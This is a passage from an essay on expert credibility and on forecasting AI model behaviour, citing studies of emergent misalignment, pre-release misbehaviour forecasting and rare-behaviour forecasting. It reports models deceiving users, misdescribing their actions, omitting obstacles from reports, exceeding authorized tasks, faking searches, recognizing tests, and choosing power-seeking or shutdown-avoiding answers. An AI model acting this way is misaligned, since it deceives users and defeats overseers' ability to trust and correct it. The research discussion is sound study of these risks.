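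A fair count also includes misses. LeCompte reports that Tetlock tried giving forecasters extra credit for bold predictions that came true, but no reasonable bonus made up for the hedgehogs' mistakes. In the example, a miss sharply lowers the probability of skill because skilled forecasters rarely miss. After two independent successes and one miss, that probability is 34%, lower than after a single success. Kaplan's mistaken advice about model size was a technical recommendation, so it would be harsh to treat it as a failed bold call. Still, a listener who counts the successful loss forecasts should also know about the advice.

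A defender of the scaling researchers could object that 30% is far too high an estimate of how many unskilled forecasters would have made the right call, because most experts doubted scaling. If the figure were only 5%, one success would raise the chance that a forecaster is skilled to 80%. The objection is good, but settling it requires knowing how many people backed bigger models in 2019 and why, since some may have reasoned carefully from the measurements and others may just have been enthusiastic about big computers.

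Even an 80% chance that a researcher is skilled at predictions like the one about scaling would not mean an 80% chance that they are good at predicting AI systems' dispositions. Tetlock's results suggest that some of the skill would carry over to similar questions, but the 2022 tournament gives no reason to think that it would make someone's view of long-term risk more reliable.

### Whose success people hear about

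Listeners mostly hear from forecasters who turned out to be right. In the example, 600 of the 1,000 forecasters got the first prediction wrong, including 40 of the skilled ones, and interviewers have little reason to ask them what will happen next. The people who bet on scaling include the heads of large AI companies. Someone who bet just as boldly in 2019 on a method that failed is unlikely to be interviewed on television about AI risk.

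This selection misleads people most when they don't know how many calls a forecaster has made. An unskilled forecaster who makes five independent bold calls has an 83% chance of getting at least one right. If everyone makes five such calls, and an audience hears only that a particular forecaster got one right, it should raise its estimate that he is skilled from 20% to just 23%, because nearly everyone will have at least one success.

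Public attention may also favor overconfident people. Tetlock found that experts in demand were "more overconfident than their colleagues who eked out existences far from the limelight" (quoted in Menand, *Everybody's an Expert*). Kahneman and Klein add that people who succeed by luck are prone to believe they have skill. A famous forecaster's confidence may therefore result partly from his success, and it shouldn't count as further evidence that he is right.

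The same selection effect applies to people who warn about AI. If thousands of people had written essays like Daniel Kokotajlo's in 2021, one of them might have looked prescient by luck. Few people did, so selection explains less of his success.

Mellers and her colleagues avoided the problem by choosing their best forecasters based on the first 25 questions and judging them on the rest. People could test scaling researchers the same way by starting with everyone who publicly backed scaling by 2020, including those who are no longer well known, and scoring each person's predictions since then about how models would behave.

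## How well model behavior has been predicted

Judging how well scaling researchers predict model behavior requires predictions they made before the results were known. Few researchers of any kind have published such predictions. Nobody predicted one of the most discussed recent findings about model behavior, as far as its discoverers know.

### Emergent misalignment

In early 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues gave GPT-4o a little extra training, called *fine-tuning*, on a narrow set of examples. OpenAI had already trained the model to be helpful and harmless. In each example, a user who seemed inexperienced asked for code, and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw without mentioning the flaw.

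The team then asked the model about subjects unrelated to programming. Many of its answers were normal, but in others it gave malicious advice, deceived the user or praised the Nazis. In the 2026 podcast interview *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning* (80,000 Hours), Evans recalled asking the model which historical figures it would invite to dinner, and said it listed leading Nazis with detailed reasons for each. The team named the effect *emergent misalignment*, and Nature later published the study.

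When the researchers removed the flaws from the code and repeated the training, the effect disappeared. It also mostly disappeared when the users in the examples asked for flawed code, for instance for a computer security class. Evans thinks the model changes the personality of the assistant it plays to fit the examples. An assistant who is malicious in general may fit them more easily than one who is malicious only when writing Python. He says he and his colleagues don't have a full explanation.

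What people expected beforehand matters because the result can seem obvious once explained. The supplement to the Nature version, *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, states that, to the team's knowledge, nobody had predicted this type of behavior. Before publishing, the team also gave researchers a list of possible results that included the real ones and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers found the real results highly surprising.

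Evans calls this "a little survey", so we can't use it to estimate what share of the field would have been surprised. But it is better evidence than people's memories, because the respondents didn't know which results were real and so couldn't convince themselves they had known all along.

Some people say they expected fine-tuning to generalize in odd ways. They may have, but it is much easier to predict that something will go wrong than to predict what will. Suppose a researcher was 80% sure that training on flawed code would change the model's behavior elsewhere in some strange way, and she could think of 20 equally likely ways. If one of them then happened, her general forecast was right, but she had given that specific outcome only a 4% chance. Her forecast would have been a good reason to test the model widely before releasing it, but little help to someone who needed to know whether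 the model would lie.

The same distinction applies to claims about future systems. The claim that training is unpredictable and could go badly wrong is a general forecast. Predicting a specific disposition, such as that advanced AI systems will seek power or that they will stay honest, requires much better evidence.

Another objection is that many models barely show the effect, so someone who didn't expect it would often have been right. After training on the flawed code, GPT-4o-mini showed almost no effect and GPT-3.5 showed very little, while GPT-4.1 showed more than GPT-4o. Evans suggests that weaker models may not understand why it is bad to hide a flaw in a beginner's code.

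This objection makes it harder to forecast behavior the way researchers forecast loss, by extending a trend from small models. A forecaster who had fine-tuned only small models on this code would have seen almost no effect and would probably have predicted almost none for GPT-4o. Researchers now know that the effect grows with model size, so they can extend that trend. But Evans says that other narrow datasets produce the effect in weaker models, so the trend depends on the data as well as the model.

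Knowing about emergent misalignment hasn't made similar problems easy to anticipate, either. Evans describes a more recent case in which Anthropic trained models to answer every request, including harmful ones, to measure how dangerous its models would be without safeguards. The trained models turned out to have some malicious tendencies, which Anthropic hadn't intended, and its researchers used them in their work without realizing this. Evans thinks that learning to help people do bad things probably gave the models a somewhat bad disposition in general. This explanation is plausible and closely resembles the one for the flawed code, but apparently nobody at Anthropic had applied it in time.

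### What developers expected

A company's decision to release a model is some evidence of how it expects the model to behave. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o days after releasing it, because the new version flattered users too much. OpenAI presumably hadn't expected this. But a decision to release a model isn't a forecast of how often it will flatter people, so we can't say how wrong OpenAI was.

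GPT-6.1 Astra is a similar case, except that OpenAI found the problem before release. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reported that OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October. In internal tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes described its actions inaccurately, and tended to go beyond the tasks OpenAI had authorized without checking first. OpenAI announced in late September that it had shelved the release.

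The planned date suggests that OpenAI thought the model would probably be good enough, but not how confident it was. OpenAI might have planned an October launch even if it saw a 30% chance of failure. So the change of plan is only weak evidence that OpenAI is bad at predicting behavior. It's better evidence that OpenAI had to test the model to learn about its dispositions.

In November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). OpenAI had paused training of its most capable systems and resumed only after cutting off their internet access. The system card, OpenAI's description of the model's tests and risks, compares GPT-6.2 Astra and a companion model with the earlier GPT-6 Astra. A passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the new models had similar results on most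 alignment tests but were more likely to omit known obstacles from reports on their work.

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 partly because of how the model described its work to users. OpenAI therefore knew that this kind of honesty needed attention, yet GPT-6.2 still did worse than GPT-6 on one part of it. OpenAI may have tried and failed to fix the problem, or decided that the remaining problem was tolerable. Without a forecast made before training, outsiders can't tell whether the result surprised the company.

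### Forecasting how often a model will misbehave

OpenAI has made some forecasts of model behavior that it can check against what happens after release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying details and cut each one off after a user message. They had a new model write the next reply. An AI grader checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehavior, such as producing forbidden sexual content or deceiving the user about which tools the model had used. If the grader found one kind of misbehavior in 5 of every 100,000 replies, the researchers predicted the same rate after release. To check the predictions, they later ran the same grader on real conversations with the released model.

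The method works partly because it uses ordinary conversations. Models can often recognize a standard safety test, and they may behave differently when they do. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it labeled at least 98.9% of standard test transcripts as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. The rate for simulated conversations was much closer to the rate for real ones.

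The team analyzed about 1.3 million conversations with four models from the GPT-5 series. On average, its forecasts were off by a factor of about 1.75. When the rate of a kind of misbehavior rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecast got the direction right 84% of the time. OpenAI's usual approach is to test models on difficult prompts that made earlier models misbehave. For the kinds of misbehavior where the team could compare the two methods, the difficult prompts got the direction right 54% of the time, barely better than chance, while simulation got it right 92% of the time.

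These results are encouraging, and they show that a careful method can forecast some behavior. But on the most rigorous test, which used GPT-5.4, the simulation did only about as well as assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The researchers fixed their forecasts for this test before looking at the outcomes. The simulation beat the same-rate assumption on 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehavior, and its average score was no better.

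The researchers point out that the simulation did better where the rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, beating a forecast of no change in 8 of 11 cases. However, that forecast is bound to do badly on cases picked because something changed, and nobody knows before release which cases those will be. A developer that can tolerate some false alarms could still use the simulation to warn of large changes.

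The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched for something. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real system, which better engineering could reduce. They estimate that without these differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

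Calculator hacking is also the only new kind of misbehavior the team knows of in ChatGPT conversations with these models. It first appeared in GPT-5.1. The researchers found that their method would have revealed it before release, but they tested this when they already knew about the behavior. For GPT-5.4, they predicted that no new kind would appear above a rate of about 3 in 100,000, and they found none.

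Even a model's actual rate of misbehavior is hard to determine. For a typical kind of misbehavior, the rate varied more while one model was in use than from one model to the next. Users ask for different things from week to week, and OpenAI changes the instructions it gives a model after release. By contrast, a finished model's loss on a fixed text stays the same, so loss forecasters have a much steadier quantity to predict.

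OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss shortly after the training run began, whereas Williams and colleagues couldn't predict GPT-5.4's misbehavior until they had a trained model to put into the simulation. They completed the final forecasts only after the model's release, because they had improved their method in the meantime. Forecasting how an existing model will behave with real users is useful to a company about to release it. But most public arguments about future AI are about the dispositions of models that don't exist yet, which these forecasts don't cover.

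OpenAI employees did this work with private conversations and the company's graders, so outsiders cannot verify much of it. They can, however, try the method themselves. When the team used WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. With this data, the team correctly predicted which of two models would behave better 64% of the time. Outsiders could therefore use the method for a rough check of a company's reassurance about its next model.

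### Forecasting rare behavior

A simulation is likely to miss very rare failures. If a model does something terrible once in every 10 million conversations, a simulation of 1 million conversations has about a 10% chance of including at least one case. A popular chatbot would still produce many cases because it has so many conversations.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to forecast failures that testers haven't seen. A model can answer the same query differently each time. A query might produce a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries, so a tester who tries it a few times will probably see nothing wrong. The researchers estimate the probability that each query in a test set will produce a harmful answer, which they call its *elicitation probability*, and use these estimates to forecast the highest probability in a much larger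 set.

Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n reaches or exceeds. It is roughly the highest probability a tester should expect to find among n queries. The researchers found that

−ln Q(n) = An^(−s)

where A and s are numbers fitted to the ten riskiest queries in the test set. This is a power law, like the law for loss without a floor, but n is the number of queries instead of the amount of computing power.

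Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has a 0.03% probability (Q) of eliciting a harmful answer, so −ln Q is about 8. The riskiest of 1,000 has a probability of 1.8%, so −ln Q is about 4. If −ln Q keeps halving with each tenfold increase in queries, it will be 2 at 10,000 queries and 1 at 100,000, which correspond to probabilities of about 14% and 37%. A developer who had tested 1,000 queries and hardly ever seen a harmful answer would learn that the riskiest of 100,000 will probably produce one over a third of the time.

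The team tested this on Anthropic's Claude models. In one set of tests, the harmful behavior was giving information about how to make dangerous chemical or biological substances. When the researchers used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over all the combinations they tried, 72% were. The average error on a logarithmic scale was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts missed by much more than a factor of ten. A simpler statistical method had an average error of a factor of about 250.

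To study dispositions more directly, the researchers wrote 100,000 sets of instructions that gave Claude different jobs and personalities. They then asked it multiple-choice questions in which one answer involved seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere, and forecast how likely Claude would be to pick that answer under the worst instructions. Their average error was 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the simpler method.

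Their advantage was smaller in the case that would matter most to a developer. When none of the instructions in the test set had made Claude favor the bad answer, their average error was 14 points, compared with 18 for the simpler method. A model may also behave differently on a real task than in a quiz.

Anthropic's summary of the research, *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, compares the method to measuring a lake's temperature at a few shallow depths and calculating how cold it is further down. Another lake would need new measurements. Similarly, the values of A and s describe one model with one kind of query. The next model may have different values, which the formula doesn't predict. Jones and colleagues also assumed that people would use the model much as the testers did. They checked none of their forecasts beyond 500,000 queries, although a model in public use may process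 billions a day.

This paper is the best example so far of scaling expertise helping with a question about behavior. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 scaling study, is one of its ten authors, and its central idea would come naturally to a scaling researcher. It replaces a yes-or-no result with a quantity that changes smoothly, finds a power law in small samples and extends it to much larger ones. Some of the tests also link directly to loss, because the behavior was writing one particular harmful sentence, and −ln of that sentence's probability is the model's total loss on its tokens.

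Still, the formula's shape comes from extreme value theory, a branch of statistics about the largest values in a sample, so a statistician who had never trained a model might have suggested it. The author list also doesn't show who had which idea. The paper is a reason to think that Kaplan's methods can be useful for studying behavior, and it gives him some track record in that area, but it doesn't support another scaling researcher's general opinion about whether future models will be honest.

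### Forecasting from the training data

The forecasts described so far require a finished model. In *Alignment Forecasting* (September 2026), Chen, Lee and colleagues tried to predict how fine-tuning would change a model before the training took place. This is similar to the flawed-code case, where people failed to foresee the result. The forecaster receives a description of the model, the new training data and a named kind of misbehavior, such as flattery or deception. It estimates the probability that training on the data will make that misbehavior meaningfully more common.

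The researchers built a benchmark of more than 5,000 such questions from 17 models, 32 training datasets and 16 kinds of misbehavior. Some datasets contained subtly bad advice or deliberately poor work, some were harmless, and others mixed bad examples into realistic training data. To find the right answers, the researchers fine-tuned the models and gave them 200 multiple-choice questions for each kind of misbehavior. They counted a change only if it was statistically significant and larger than the drift that harmless training produces.

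The five most capable models and some of the datasets were reserved for the final test, so a forecaster had to learn from weaker models and predict what would happen to stronger ones on unfamiliar data. The misbehavior increased in about 22% of the 426 test cases.

The researchers report AUROC, the probability that a forecaster gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen case in which the misbehavior increased than to one in which it didn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

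| Forecasting method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The model forecasts its own change | 0.448 |
| Best of 17 leading AI models, asked directly | 0.653 |
| An open model trained on the benchmark's answers | 0.682 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, given the four measurements described below | 0.785 |
| A simple formula that combines the four measurements | 0.801 |

The best method starts with an AI model that searches the training data for bad patterns and writes a report. A second step scores how consistently the data would teach the misbehavior in question and how broadly it would teach misbehavior in general. A logistic regression, a standard way to turn several measurements into a probability, then combines these two scores with how often the misbehavior had increased in earlier experiments and how often the model already showed it. The regression gives most of the weight to the score for misbehavior in general.

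An AUROC of 0.801 is well above chance, but the method was right only 70% of the time on a set of cases in which the misbehavior increased exactly half the time. Its Brier score was 0.134, where 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst. Answering 22% for every case would have scored about 0.17. With the same measurements, GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the cases almost as well as the formula, but it scored 0.206 because its probabilities were badly off. A forecaster can therefore be good at spotting which models are riskier and still be wrong about how large the risks are. This is a reason for caution about experts' numerical estimates of the danger from AI.

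Scaling laws played little part in this success. Chen and colleagues found that the dataset mattered more than the model or the kind of misbehavior, so the best method relies mainly on the data. They also tried something closer to a scaling forecast, in which an AI model was given results showing how weaker models had changed after training on the same data. It did worse than the formula, which had no such results for that data. This wasn't a fair test of scaling methods, because nobody fitted a curve to the weaker models' results. The researchers did choose a simple formula because more flexible ones did worse on models stronger than those they were fitted to, a lesson scaling researchers would recognize.

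None of the ten people who wrote the 2020 scaling study is an author of this paper or the one by Williams and colleagues, while Tomek Korbak of OpenAI worked on both papers. If anyone is starting to build a record of forecasting models' dispositions, it is researchers like him, who are mostly unknown to the public.

The benchmark covers only part of the problem. It uses 1,000 training examples at a time, while developers use far more data and also train models by trial and error. Someone must also name the misbehavior before asking for a forecast. The people who failed to foresee emergent misalignment would have had to think of praise for Nazis before they could estimate its probability. Chen and colleagues suggest asking whether a dataset will cause any misalignment, which would help, but they haven't tested the idea.

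Multiple-choice questions may also be a poor guide to real behavior. When the researchers used their forecasts to remove risky examples from a real dataset, four models trained on the rest usually did better on these questions than models trained on the full dataset. But the one model they tested in longer conversations designed to expose bad behavior showed no clear benefit.

### Surprises and a fair test

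Emergent misalignment became famous because it was surprising. If Betley's team had trained a model on flawed code and it had only written more flawed code, few people would have heard of the experiment. So a list of famous surprises doesn't show how often researchers are wrong about model behavior.

Suppose researchers correctly predict the results of 180 out of 200 experiments. If they publish 15 of the 20 surprising results but only 18 of the 180 expected ones, surprises will make up 45% of the published results. A reader would then think the researchers were wrong almost half the time, when they were wrong 10% of the time.

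The pre-publication survey has the same weakness. The team asked about an experiment whose result it already found surprising, so it had chosen a question that most people were likely to get wrong. The survey is good evidence that researchers failed to foresee this result, but not of how well they foresee the results of ordinary experiments.

Selective publication can also make forecasting look better than it is. A company has more reason to publish a forecasting method that worked than one that failed, and both Anthropic and OpenAI tested their own methods on their own models. Williams and colleagues reduced this problem by recording in advance what they expected to find. They also reported that the simulation predicted no better than assuming no change, which makes their other results more believable.

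In a fair test, an independent group would choose at random from experiments that researchers already plan to run, before anyone knew the results. Scaling researchers, alignment researchers, critics of the AI companies and good general forecasters would all give probabilities for the same specific outcomes, including "none of the above". The organizers would publish every forecast and result, and would also score a few simple rules, such as predicting no change, for comparison.

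The test would need many questions. If someone whose true accuracy is 60% answers 50 independent yes-or-no questions, luck could easily give them a score from 46% to 74%. With 400 questions, the range shrinks to 55% to 65%. Questions about the same model or training data tend to have similar outcomes, so the organizers would need more questions in practice.

Chen and colleagues have already built most of what a first test of human forecasters would require. Someone could give their test questions to people who haven't seen the answers, instead of to AI models. The researchers designed many of the datasets to cause misbehavior, so the questions aren't a random sample of what companies do, but they weren't chosen for their surprising results. If the people who had best forecast loss or capabilities also did best on these questions, there would finally be direct evidence for trusting them more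 about behavior, mainly that of models like the ones in the test.

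## How much to discount a claim

Until someone runs such a test on human forecasters, a listener has to guess how much a researcher's record on scaling is worth when the researcher talks about alignment. It is sensible to give the record some credit, because there is evidence that forecasting skill partly carries over between similar questions. The credit should be only partial, because a model's loss reveals little about its dispositions. It should also shrink as a claim gets further from anything the researcher has been right about, and a short calculation shows how fast.

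### A witness who may be guessing

In *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments* (2002), the philosophers Bovens and Hartmann asked how much a scientist should believe a reading from an instrument that may not work. They also applied their model to witnesses in a 2003 book. In the model, a source either always tells the truth or is a randomizer, whose reports have no connection with the truth. The listener doesn't know which kind the source is but can assign a probability to each.

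Even a good forecaster is sometimes wrong, so the version for scaling researchers should be less strict. Suppose a researcher who is reliable on a question asserts a claim 95% of the time if it is true and 5% of the time if it is false. The *transfer weight*, t, is the probability that he is as reliable on the new question as he was on loss. If he isn't, he asserts the claim half the time, whether or not it is true. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured them.

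Although real people don't answer interview questions at random, Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020) explain in *Formal models of source reliability* that random answers are a convenient way to represent how little a listener knows about why an unreliable source says one thing and not another.

The probability that the researcher asserts the claim is

0.95t + 0.5(1 − t) if the claim is true

0.05t + 0.5(1 − t) if the claim is false

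The likelihood ratio is the upper figure divided by the lower one. The listener turns his earlier probability into odds and multiplies them by this ratio to get his new odds. For example, a probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. A ratio of 19 makes the odds 19 to 9, which is a probability of 68%.

| Transfer weight (t) | Likelihood ratio | 10% becomes | 50% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 68% | 95% |
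| 0.5 | 2.6 | 23% | 73% |
| 0.2 | 1.4 | 14% | 59% |
| 0 | 1 | 10% | 50% |

The ratio falls much faster than t because a reliable researcher rarely asserts anything false. A 10% doubt about whether the researcher's reliability carries over halves the ratio, from 19 to 9.5. When t is 0.5, the researcher asserts a false claim 27.5% of the time, and the possibility that he is guessing accounts for 25 of those percentage points.

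A listener can choose t by breaking the distance into steps. He might think there is a 50% chance that the researcher's reliability on loss carries over to capabilities and, if it does, a 40% chance that it also carries over to dispositions. He would then use a t of 0.5 for claims about capabilities and 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 for claims about dispositions.

Like scaling researchers, alignment specialists should get a t well below 1 for claims about systems much smarter than people, and so should critics who are sure that the danger is imaginary. Ballantyne points out that someone can be a real expert in a field whose evidence is incomplete or misleading, as Isaac Newton was in the physics of his day.

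### When the speaker has a motive

The calculation so far assumes that a researcher who is guessing has no preference between the answers. Bovens and Hartmann allow their randomizer to favor one answer, and a motive can bias a researcher's guesses in the same way.

If a claim suits a researcher with a t of 0.2, so that he would assert it 90% of the time when guessing, the likelihood ratio drops from 1.4 to 1.25, and a 10% probability rises only to 12%. If the claim goes against his interests, so that he would assert it only 10% of the time when guessing, the ratio is 3, and 10% becomes 25%. The second claim is much better evidence, even though his record and t are the same in both cases.

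If a researcher has a motive to make a claim, that claim is weaker evidence, and the opposite claim from him is stronger evidence. For example, if he would call his company's model safe 90% of the time when guessing, a listener who hears him call it unsafe should divide the odds that it is safe by 3.

Alvin Goldman's *Experts* (2001), a philosopher's guide to choosing between people who claim expertise, cites a comparison of published cancer drug studies that suggests how strongly conclusions can lean toward a funder's interests. Of the studies of new drugs funded by nonprofit organizations, 38% reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. The gap doesn't prove bias, because companies may have funded studies of more promising drugs. But a reader should pay close attention when a company-funded study comes out against the drug.

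In this calculation, a researcher's motive matters only when he is guessing, so it makes no difference when t is 1. That gives too much credit to someone who would lie about what he knows. Goldman adds that interests can distort an expert's sincere opinions. A listener who suspects either problem should lower t as well.

### When several speakers agree

If a listener starts at 50%, one researcher with a t of 0.2 raises the probability only to 59%. Five independent ones raise it to 86%, because their likelihood ratios of 1.44 each multiply to about 6.2. If four of the five are only repeating the fifth, the probability stays at 59%.

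Goldman proves that repetition adds nothing. When X and Y assert the same claim, their combined likelihood ratio is the ratio for X alone, multiplied by

P(Y agrees with X, if the claim is true) / P(Y agrees with X, if the claim is false)

If Y believes whatever X says, his agreement isn't evidence that X is right, because he would also agree if X were wrong. The same is true if Y agrees only 80% of the time, provided he agrees equally often whether X is right or wrong. Y's agreement is evidence only if he is more likely to agree when X is right, perhaps because he ran his own experiment or tried hard to find a mistake in X's argument.

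Most real cases lie between copying and independence. Goldman notes that people in the same field are often influenced by the same third person even when they don't influence each other. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026), a study of how language models combine reports, calculates that three agreeing reports count as about 1.7 independent reports when their accuracy has a correlation of 0.3, and as about 1.3 when the correlation is 0.6. If five AI researchers who have worked together and read the same papers counted as 2.5 independent ones, they would raise a 50% probability to 71%.

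In *When experts disagree*, David Coady objects that the principle behind Goldman's proof isn't true in general. It could fail, for example, if an alignment specialist checked a scaling researcher's past statements about model behavior, found them accurate and started repeating his views. Even if she hadn't tested his latest claim, her decision to rely on him would be a reason to raise his t, which it wouldn't be if she had chosen him because he is famous. If t rises from 0.2 to 0.5, the ratio for his claim rises from 1.4 to 2.6.

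A person who repeats his own opinion adds no evidence either, because someone who makes the same prediction on five podcasts would do so even if it had started as a guess. This is consistent with Bovens and Hartmann's proof that a second matching reading from the same instrument always adds some support, because they assume that a broken instrument produces each reading at random and so would probably soon contradict itself.

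Agreement between independent speakers is stronger evidence when the claim is odd. *Testimony* (2003), a chapter in Bovens and Hartmann's book, discusses why people sometimes trust independent witnesses more when they tell a less plausible story. Suppose that two independent speakers, each with a t of 0.2, make a strange and specific prediction that a guesser would make only 10% of the time. Each has a likelihood ratio of 3, so their combined ratio is 9, and a listener who thought the prediction was 20% likely should now think it is 69% likely. If two speakers agree on an ordinary claim, its probability rises from 50% to only 67%. Several independent predictions of emergent misalignment would have been impressive for the same reason.

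Listeners usually can't tell how much speakers have influenced each other unless the speakers explain. The forum post *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* recommends that speakers do so, and suggests asking anyone who gives a forecast how they arrived at it. Someone who answers "that's what people at the AI companies think" may be right, but a listener who has already heard from those people shouldn't count the answer as additional evidence.

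### Alarm, reassurance and stakes

The calculation doesn't depend on whether a claim is frightening. When t is 0.2 and the speaker has no motive, an alarm multiplies the odds of danger by 1.44 and a reassurance divides them by 1.44. The stakes change how likely a disaster has to be before people should act, but they don't make it more likely. Many people still feel that a warning deserves more belief because ignoring a true one could be disastrous.

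A claim can change a decision even after a heavy discount. Suppose that a precaution, such as an extra month of testing, costs 1/20 of the loss it would avert. On average, it is worth taking if the risk is above 5%. A listener who puts the risk at 4% would skip it. After an alarm from a researcher with a t of 0.2, he should raise his estimate to 5.7% and take the precaution. Another listener, who starts at 6% and hears a reassurance from an equally reliable researcher, should lower his estimate to 4.2% and skip it.

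They could do this because both listeners started close to 5%. Someone who starts at 30% should still put the risk at about 23% after the reassurance, so he should keep the precaution. Only a reassuring speaker with a t of about 0.87 or more could bring him below 5%. Someone who starts at 1% would need an alarm from a speaker with a t of at least 0.75 before the precaution was worth taking. A listener should therefore ask how close he is to changing his mind before spending much effort on judging the speaker's credibility.

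The threshold also depends on the precaution. If halting development for a year would cause a loss of 10 and prevent the same loss of 20, it is worthwhile only if the warning has more than a 50% chance of being right. If the extra month of testing would prevent the loss only half the time, its threshold rises from 5% to 10%. So someone can support more testing while thinking a warning is probably wrong, or oppose a long halt without thinking the risk is negligible.

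When the possible loss is large enough, the speaker's credibility hardly matters. If a precaution would avert a loss 20,000 times as large as the burden it imposes, it is worth taking when the chance of that loss is above 0.005%. Few listeners would be confident enough to put the chance lower than that on anyone's word. The useful questions are then whether the precaution would work, what other drawbacks it has, and whether it carries a large risk of its own.

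### Three claims by one researcher

Suppose Ruth, a researcher at an AI company, has forecast the loss of its last few models very accurately. In an interview, she predicts that the next model will have a final loss within 0.02 nats of her forecast, that it will be able to complete a software project that takes a skilled person two weeks, and that it will be honest even when it believes nobody is observing it. For simplicity, assume that the listener gave each prediction a 50% chance beforehand and that Ruth has no motive to favor either answer. His new probability for each prediction is then 0.5 + 0.45t.

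For the loss, t can be close to 1, but it shouldn't be exactly 1 because the company may have changed its training method since the small runs Ruth used. If t is 0.95, the listener should now give her forecast about 93%.

For the software project, 0.5 is more reasonable. Ruth has a trend to extend, but it is less steady than the trend in loss. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, measures the length of the cybersecurity tasks that models can complete on their own. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that AISI estimated in November 2025 that this length doubled every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and two new models then did substantially better than either estimate implied. The first estimate means the length grows by a factor of 2.8 in a year, and the second means a factor of 5.9. Ruth could extend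 the trend very carefully and still be badly wrong about when a model will manage two weeks of work. The listener should go from 50% to about 73%.

Ruth might reply that other estimates support hers. METR estimates a doubling every 4.2 months for software tasks, and Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI considers its results consistent with that estimate. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives roughly four months. METR and AISI used different tasks, so their agreement is substantial evidence, although they tested some of the same models. Anthropic presents its figure as evidence from outside the company, so it shouldn't count as a third measurement.

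Ruth's loss forecasts justify a t of perhaps 0.2 for claims about honesty, so her assurance that the model will be honest should raise the listener's probability of that only from 50% to 59%. If he thinks someone in her job would give this assurance 90% of the time when guessing, his probability should rise only to 55%. If she had instead warned that the model would deceive people when unobserved, despite the same motive to reassure, his probability that it will be honest should fall from 50% to 25%. If he thought a warning would suit her company just as well as an assurance, it should fall only to 41%.

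An interviewer may summarize this by saying that a leading forecaster expects a model that can work alone for two weeks and be trusted while doing so. If a listener treats capability and honesty as independent, the chance that both predictions come true is 0.73 × 0.59, or about 43%. The listener shouldn't give the combined prediction the 93% that Ruth has earned for her predictions of loss.

Ruth could earn a higher t on honesty with a good record of forecasting how often earlier models would deceive their users.

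### What a lay listener can check

Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a novice can use to decide which expert to trust: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, the judgment of people who assess experts (including formal credentials), the experts' interests, and their track records. In the calculation above, interests determine how a guesser would lean, and agreement determines how many reports to count. The other three mostly help a listener choose t.

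Goldman thinks that a track record may be the best evidence, but a novice doesn't know the answers in the expert's field, so it isn't obvious how he could tell which of the expert's past answers were right. Goldman's solution is that a question only experts can answer at one time can be easy for everybody later. For example, hardly anyone can work out today whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens.

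Ruth's three claims differ in how easily people can check them. Her company will know the final loss when training ends and can publish it with her forecast. Once the model is on sale, people can give it two-week projects and see whether it finishes them. But her claim about its honesty when unobserved may never be settled, because investigators who find no deception may have missed it.

Neil Levy doubts that Goldman's list helps much, arguing in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* that novices need expertise to apply it properly. Even a good track record can be hard to interpret. If a mechanic replaces your brake pads and the new ones work, you know that he can fit brake pads but not whether you needed them. Similarly, when a company trains a model to stop giving a bad answer, the improvement doesn't show that this answer was the right thing to worry about.

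Arguments are hard for outsiders to judge too. Goldman distinguishes *direct* justification, in which the listener can see that an argument is good, from *indirect* justification, in which he infers from the way someone argues that she probably knows more than her opponent. For example, she may answer every objection while her opponent fails to answer her objections. Levy replies that a well-prepared debater will usually beat a real expert at this, since experts often aren't skilled debaters. A listener can more simply check whether Ruth addresses an obvious objection at all. If she says that her company's models are honest and never mentions that a model may recognize when it is being tested, the listener has some evidence that she hasn't considered the question carefully.

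Credentials are easy to look up, but a listener has to check what they certify. A prize for work on training efficiency shows that experts in that field admire Ruth. For her claim about honesty, it would be more useful to know what people who study deception in models think of her work on it. Those people may disagree, and then, Levy says, the novice again has to decide which experts to trust. Goldman also suggests that people trained by a proven expert probably share some of the expert's ability. This supports giving Ruth's students some credit for loss forecasts, but not for claims about honesty, since Ruth has no record on honesty herself.

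Experts' interests are among the easiest things for a novice to find out, but they are hard to compare. Levy also thinks experts' independence is much harder to judge than Goldman suggests, because scientists constantly have to rely on one another and only specialists can tell when they rely on one another too much.

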